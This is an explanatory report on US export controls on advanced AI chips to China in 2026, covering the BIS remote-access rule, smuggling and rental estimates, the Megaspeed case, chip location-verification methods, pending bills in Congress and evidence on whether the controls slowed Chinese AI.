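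Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. The rule also does not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but hears nothing from BIS. Operators that continue without a licence face "future export restrictions", which would be serious for a business that must keep buying new chips.

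BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for companies such as online shops and social media platforms. The customer must use the chips only for that purpose, and the supplier must report the access to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A Chinese video company could use thousands of rented chips to choose what its users see next, but it would lose the exception if it also trained a chatbot on them. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS will depend heavily on what the operator can observe and what it reports.

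### Five countries and the UAE

The November rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips be diverted. It will weigh each country's own export controls and cooperation when it reviews applications, and it can add more countries. It also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

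Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule. It would still need one under section 744.24 to provide more than 12 million TPP there to a Chinese company. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, though Trump has also spoken of restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad. It is unclear how he would do that.

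The November rule's licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but there it mostly continues an old requirement. A July rule from BIS, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE into a more favoured country group but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for government agencies and approved companies. A&O Shearman reports that the November rule preserves this arrangement and presumes approval for other buyers. The July rule largely explains why Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the places with a new licence requirement, while Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that it keeps its favourable treatment.

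The approved companies include certain American AI companies, their UAE subsidiaries, and two companies based in the UAE. These two must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. End-use controls still apply to approved companies, so they need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

### Chip designers and model weights

The November rule also tightens the checks on factories that BIS introduced in January 2025. A factory or packaging company now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS has made it harder to rely on a statement about the finished chip when the designer or its parent company is based in a restricted country or one of the five newly controlled ones (National Law Review, 2026). This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips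 through a designer in Singapore. The rule also affects countries that BIS did not name, such as Israel. According to Holland & Knight, designers headquartered there cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time. The repeal removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A controlled chip made in Taiwan therefore remains under US jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server.

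In June 2026 the United States applied export law to AI models in another way, through a licence letter covering Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter can deal with particular models from one company, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of any closed model above a compute threshold.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of the November rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but in many of the cases the rule covers, no product moves or changes hands. BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips, since end-use controls have long restricted what buyers may do with American products. However, WilmerHale points out that BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. Congress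 has not passed the bill, and a court might ask why BIS wanted it if it already had the power.

BIS has weakened its position further by claiming that the 2023 rule always covered companies that rent most of a data centre's capacity. Exporters that read the rule more narrowly may have broken the law without knowing it, and BIS advises them to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a prohibition that nobody had noticed. Exporters could answer that BIS had said its rules did not cover computing services.

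Most large operators will probably comply without waiting for a court, because a lawsuit could take years and they need new chips in the meantime. Smaller companies whose customers are mainly Chinese have less to lose by resisting. The terms of the first licences will also matter, since case-by-case review lets BIS allow a great deal of Chinese access or almost none without changing the rule.

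## How do restricted buyers still get computing power, and how is that policed?

Chinese companies can still use chips they are not allowed to import. Some get them through diversion, in which an exporter legally ships the chips to a third country and someone there sends them on to China without a licence. Others rent chips in data centres abroad. Chinese companies also own many chips they bought before a rule covered them, such as the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023. Diversion breaks US law, but keeping old stock does not. The law on renting was unclear until the November 2026 rule.

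It is hard to tell from Chinese models how well the US enforces its export controls. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. But the companies could have rented the chips in Malaysia, so DePue's claim, even if true, would not prove that anyone smuggled them.

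### How many chips do smugglers move?

Trade statistics do not identify smuggled chips, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press reports of smuggling and other evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips in China had the computing power of 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. This is a measure of total computing power at one date, so it is not directly comparable with a count of chips for one year. Chinese customers held another 1.12 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would make up about 37% of the combined total (660,000 ÷ 1,780,000).

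Prosecutors have brought cases over only part of this trade. One set of Justice Department cases involves alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to the news site Vietnam Star. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

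A larger case followed in 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the accused include an executive and another senior employee. If the allegations are true, a supplier's compliance department may not be enough to prevent diversion.

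### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Data from the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 24% estimate for October 2026, suggest that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh, who reports these figures citing Nikkei Asia, gives neither a range nor a method, so they are best treated as rough.

A share of one quarter means that Chinese companies rent one unit of computing power abroad for every three they have at home. Based on their holdings at the end of 2025, for illustration, they would be renting about 590,000 H100-equivalents if the total at home includes the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, and about 370,000 if it does not.

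Either amount is far above the limit of about 758 H100s per data centre that the November rule allows without a licence. Chinese companies would need nearly 800 unconnected data centres to rent 590,000 H100s within that limit. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licences, most of this renting will have to stop.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China, which it denies. The company started in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). It took its current name in March 2023, when all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le. Its assets then grew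 about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police made on-site checks and interviewed Alice Huang before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. These details come from a joint statement by the two departments, reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

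Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another destination. The authorities withheld Alice Huang's passport but concluded they had too little evidence that she had committed a crime. They suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role. Public records had not listed her as a director since November 2023, yet the government described her as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time of the investigation. The company says she left in August 2025.

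In December 2025 Megaspeed said that reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*.

By then US officials disagreed about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, according to an Axios report summarised by IBTimes UK. Axios's sources said Lutnick resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. They also said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room on 5 November 2026. The Commerce Department said no such conversation took place.

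Bessent made the dispute public on 13 November, when he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Three days later, President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. A person familiar with the BIS investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it. Commerce had not added any company to the list for more than a year before November, according to a CNN report relayed by Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*, so the delay may have more to do with the trade truce than with special treatment of Megaspeed.

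Chinese companies that can't legally buy advanced US AI chips can still get computing power by using smuggled chips or renting access to data centers abroad. Smugglers often use shell companies and ship through third countries to hide the final buyer. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Renting is often legal because US export controls mainly cover the transfer of chips, not remote access to them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls by investigating suspected violations, checking where exported chips end up and penalizing companies that break the rules.

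On the day of his return, 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier, but the listing also restricts every other supplier of products under US jurisdiction.

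Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, objected that BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore do almost nothing to keep Nvidia's chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, from Megaspeed. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that the worldwide rule for advanced chips already covers them, and that BIS will now presume denial when Megaspeed applies for a licence. If so, the gap is limited to slower chips made abroad.

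Members of Congress then questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling in general. In May 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Accounts of his closed-door testimony on 1 December 2026 differ. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports a statement by Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, that Huang now agreed some Nvidia chips had gone to China. But in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks says Huang spoke of American AI chips and did not specifically say Nvidia's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had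 not diverted chips, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

### What can BIS check?

Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but others go through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are also liable, and BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but the Justice Department has to indict and extradite them to bring them before an American court.

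The help BIS can expect from foreign governments has limits. Singapore's police say they do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although they do not condone companies using Singapore to get around them. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore could instead investigate whether someone had made false declarations to its own authorities.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security reported that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. By press estimates, Megaspeed alone bought Nvidia chips worth about nine times that amount.

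Avellar and Grunewald therefore look for checks that companies or independent auditors could carry out within about a year. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings for the main options.

| Check | How it works | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Follow a sample of chips through invoices, transport documents and warehouse logs | Low | Companies can forge documents |
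| On-site inspection | Count chips and compare serial numbers with records | High | Costly, and requires access abroad |
| Remote video | Inspect the site by live camera | Medium | Staff can stage the scene or fake the video |
| Random returns | Tell the owner to hand in particular chips within a day or two | High | Requires a registry and secure storage abroad |
| Signal delay | Time how quickly a chip answers a server at a known location | High | Works only when the chip is installed and online |
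| Customer checks | Search ownership records for links to restricted companies | Medium | Screens buyers before export, not afterwards |
| Cloud audits | Check how much computing power a provider gives each customer | Medium | Requires access to the provider's records |

Even inspectors who visit in person can be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and verify the identity of the staff who show them around.

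Inspectors also need to know which chips a data centre should have. BIS has records of licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds today. A registry of serial numbers and owners would let BIS spot contradictions between companies' reports. Including chips resold abroad would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which BIS may not get everywhere.

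With a registry, BIS could check a large site by having the company return a small random sample of its chips. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips in Malaysia and secretly sent 1,000 of them to China. If BIS asks for 30 chips at random, the chance that all 30 are still in Malaysia is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so BIS has about a 96% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, BIS would have to request about 300 to have a similar chance.

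Removing 30 chips out of 10,000 should disrupt the site very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, equivalent to about 45 chips a year at a site with 10,000. US officials would have more work, since an embassy or other office would have to receive each chip, store it securely and detect fakes.

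### Finding a chip by signal delay

In delay-based verification, a landmark server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Each chip proves its identity with its own secret key.

In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose that a chip registered in southern Malaysia answers a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds:

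- Total distance the signal could cover: 2 × 200 = 400 km.
- Greatest possible distance to the chip, since the signal must go there and back: 400 ÷ 2 = 200 km.
- Shortest possible reply time from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 2,000 km away: 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20 milliseconds.

The chip is not in China, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a signal would take more than 13 milliseconds to travel to Hainan and back.

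An inspector can learn much less from a slow reply. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan, or in Malaysia on a congested network. BIS would then need another way to check the chip's location. Sites close to China also need landmarks nearby, because a reply in 2 milliseconds could come from either side of a border 50 km away.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. They warn that owners can manipulate network delays, and that an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Some systems estimate distance from typical network speeds, which are slower than the physical limit, so an unusually fast connection could mislead them. The method also cannot track a chip that disappears in transit, though BIS could investigate if the chip never comes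 online.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips of all makes shipped by the end of 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not said how it would penalise customers who refuse.

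Location checks don't show who is renting a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it remotely, so BIS would have to rely on customer checks and audits of cloud providers.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to alert the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act unanimously in March 2026. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

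The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's case has become stronger since Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers. The act would also allow methods other than signal delay, including inspections and company declarations, so it does not depend on one new technology.

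Nvidia warned in August 2025 that hackers could exploit "kill switches" and backdoors in chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Sastry and colleagues share this concern about kill switches, but a location check only needs the chip to answer a message. Avellar and Grunewald would give the component that sends the answer only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. Customers may still distrust it, and Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features.

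The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, the BIS-supported bill on renting computing power, but the Senate has not. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Lawler, says controls on physical exports leave China free to use American technology through the cloud. Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By the end of November, the company supported legislation to authorise the new remote-access restrictions.

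Congress may deal with chip rental first through another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which is also due to go into the defence package. Its provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies could give BIS clearer authority over rented chips. The bill would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over changes to export rules. A third measure in the package, the Match Act, covers chipmaking equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on exports by those countries' companies. Eastland reports that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get US permission.

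## Have export controls slowed AI development in China?

China almost certainly has less computing power because of US export controls, and the controls have probably held back its chip factories. It is harder to show that they have delayed Chinese AI models, and there is very little public evidence about military use. The controls could succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, if Chinese engineers learn to do more with each chip, they may release models similar to those of their American rivals only a few months later, despite having far fewer chips.

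### How much computing power does China have?

The 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to Chinese owners exclude rented and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts domestic production, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and roughly 590,000 for rented ones to the 1.12 million gives a similar total of about 2.4 million.

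China's data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so that is a little under 3% of the output of all American designers. Feith and the Institute for Progress both favour strict controls, so Epoch AI's separate estimate is a useful check, and it is close to theirs.

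Eric Xu, one of Huawei's most senior executives, says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he admits that they are less powerful and that Huawei cannot make enough of them even for Chinese customers, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a large part of the problem. China's CXMT has started making HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026. Huawei says its newest chips use HBM of its own design, but it has not named the manufacturer. Other Chinese companies buy foreign HBM on the grey market at higher prices,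 according to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has raised chip prices in China. Huawei's Ascend 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September. American export controls explain only part of this increase, because HBM is scarce everywhere. But they make the shortage worse for Chinese companies, which cannot legally buy the most advanced memory even when a foreign supplier has some to sell.

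Huawei's growing market share can be a misleading measure of its progress. The broker Everbright Securities estimates that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. TrendForce (2026), a market research company, expects Chinese designers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The bank UBS, which counts AI processors more broadly, expects them to reach that level only in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But the domestic share also rises when sales of foreign chips fall. If Chinese companies buy 60 foreign chips and 40 Chinese ones in one year, then 5 foreign and 40 Chinese ones in the next, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 89% even though total purchases fall by more than half.

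### Have Chinese models arrived later?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Using this index, Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

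Some later estimates put China further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also warns that the gap could grow to nine months. These estimates compare different models on different tests, so they are weak evidence that the gap is growing.

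None of these estimates isolates the effect of export controls. The divide between open and closed models does not exactly match the divide between China and the United States, since OpenAI and Google also publish open models and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Companies also choose when to release their models, and an American developer may keep a better one to itself for months.

Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by Z.ai, Moonshot and others. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved this way and credits changes to the model's design. If Will DePue is right that several Chinese companies used banned Blackwell chips, their short lag shows that the controls leaked, not that the companies could have built their models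 without the chips.

Critics of the controls can point to better evidence in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147.4 and used 86 times as much training compute. Grok 4 may be an extreme case, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for that model speculative. But GPT-5, which scored 150.0, used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. A developer with much less computing power can evidently stay within months of the leaders, at least while it can learn from their published methods and perhaps from their models' answers.

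Chinese developers say that a lack of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less computing power in training. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Executives might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a disappointing product, but they also have reason to play it down to reassure investors. DeepSeek's statement about V3.2 is the most useful evidence here because it links less computing power to a particular weakness in a particular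 model.

Export controls have had much less effect on the companies that build products on these models. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, says that few such companies train their own models and that those that do rarely need the best chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### Chip factories and the military

The case that export controls have caused a delay is strongest for chipmaking. A company that cannot buy Nvidia chips can rent them in Malaysia or pay a smuggler, but a chip factory needs its lithography machines on site, and they are hard to smuggle. SMIC still cannot make the most advanced processors, and Hindustan Times attributes much of its difficulty to a lack of high-end tools. But some of the delay comes from the Dutch refusal in 2019 to let ASML ship EUV machines, rather than from the rules of 2022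 and later.

Chinese chipmaking has improved despite export controls. Imran Khalid's opinion article *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) cites an analysis in the journal *American Affairs* that found China's makers of chip equipment had matured much faster than seemed plausible a few years ago. Khalid adds that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen that could begin commercial-scale production of 7-nanometre chips in 2026. TSMC reached that stage in 2018, so China could still be many years behind even if it is progressing rapidly.

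There is much less evidence on military use, although the US government has justified the controls mainly by military risk. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach Chinese universities, among other buyers. Some Chinese universities do defence research, but a purchase does not show what the chips are for.

The military may also be the last user to run short of chips. A project that needs 1,000 H100s would take less than 0.1% of the computing power that Chinese owners are known to have, and the government could direct a company to provide it. Limits on China's chip supply are more likely to affect the military if it wants to run AI systems on a very large scale or depends on commercial models that those limits delay.

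### Do controls buy time or speed up China's chip industry?

Supporters of strict controls think a delay is valuable even if China eventually catches up. Feith argues that developers with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. A country with few chips also has to choose between training new models and running existing ones for customers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls chips the most important ingredient in AI and says that the United States and its allies have limited time to set the terms of competition with China. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

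Some supporters of the controls see them as a way to make AI safer. AI systems may become able to build their own successors without human help, and a lead of a few months could then decide who stays ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that people who think such systems would be dangerous want American developers to slow down, but believe this is feasible only if China slows down too. They hope that export controls on China will make safety rules possible in the United States.

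Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has made the best-known case against strict controls. He said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that controls push China to develop its own chips, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. The company has not lost the whole Chinese market. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

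ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) gave a similar warning three weeks before the October 2022 controls on AI chips. It predicted that broad limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American companies and might do little damage to Chinese innovation. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* says the prediction has come true, citing DeepSeek's R1, an efficient model that impressed foreign observers in early 2025.

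The controls probably encouraged efficiency, but they were not the only cause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and practical uses of AI partly because they lack chips and capital, and partly because the government wants them to. American developers can also apply the methods that DeepSeek publishes to far more chips, which limits how much efficiency helps Chinese companies close the gap.

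In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Charles Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He would combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly China can expand its chip production. Rhodium Group modelled a looser American policy, which would let Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud companies, and a stricter one, in which the United States would enforce its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraw permission to sell the H200. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

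| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

In one consultancy's scenarios, which are not forecasts, strict enforcement makes the most difference if Chinese production stays weak. Critics would object that enforcement itself makes rapid growth in that production more likely. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly and loose ones kept it slow, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. American companies would then lose sales under strict controls without the gap widening by 2030, and China would be in a stronger position afterwards. If enforcement has only a small effect on Chinese production, the stricter policy leaves a clearly larger gap. The result therefore depends most on how much enforcement speeds up Chinese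 production.

### What the H200 dispute showed

When the United States began considering licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Opponents of allowing H200 sales to China worried that the chip was much better than anything China could already buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculated that allowing the sales would cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That is a reduction by a factor of about 6.7, which matches the H200's advantage over the H20 in operations per second. But the calculation compares single chips, and China would benefit only if the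 chips arrived in large numbers.

Nvidia's H200 chips did not reach China sooner mainly because the Chinese government held them back. The United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

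By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If the figure is right, the Chinese government was keeping out nearly as much computing power as smugglers had, by Epoch AI's median estimate, brought in by the end of 2025. But the figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $18 billion, while Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

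On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. The Chinese government was therefore willing to make the country's developers pay more, or do without, to protect its chipmakers. This weakens Huang's argument because the United States cannot keep China dependent on chips that China refuses to import.

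His supporters can reply that American policy caused the refusal. ServerNews reports that Chinese officials began pressing companies to use domestic chips after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that loosening a control does not undo its effects. The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether large H200 sales would have helped Chinese developers catch up, because those sales never took place.

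### What would have happened without controls?

China was spending heavily on chips long before the 2022 controls. Its main state semiconductor fund raised $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024, according to Defence24. The 2024 increase was the largest, as critics of the controls would expect, but it is unclear from the timing alone how much of it was a response to the AI chip rules, because the United States had been tightening restrictions on technology sales to China since 2018 and demand for AI chips was growing everywhere.

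Without export controls, Chinese developers would probably still have bought fewer chips than American ones, because they have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Export controls therefore don't explain the whole gap in computing power.

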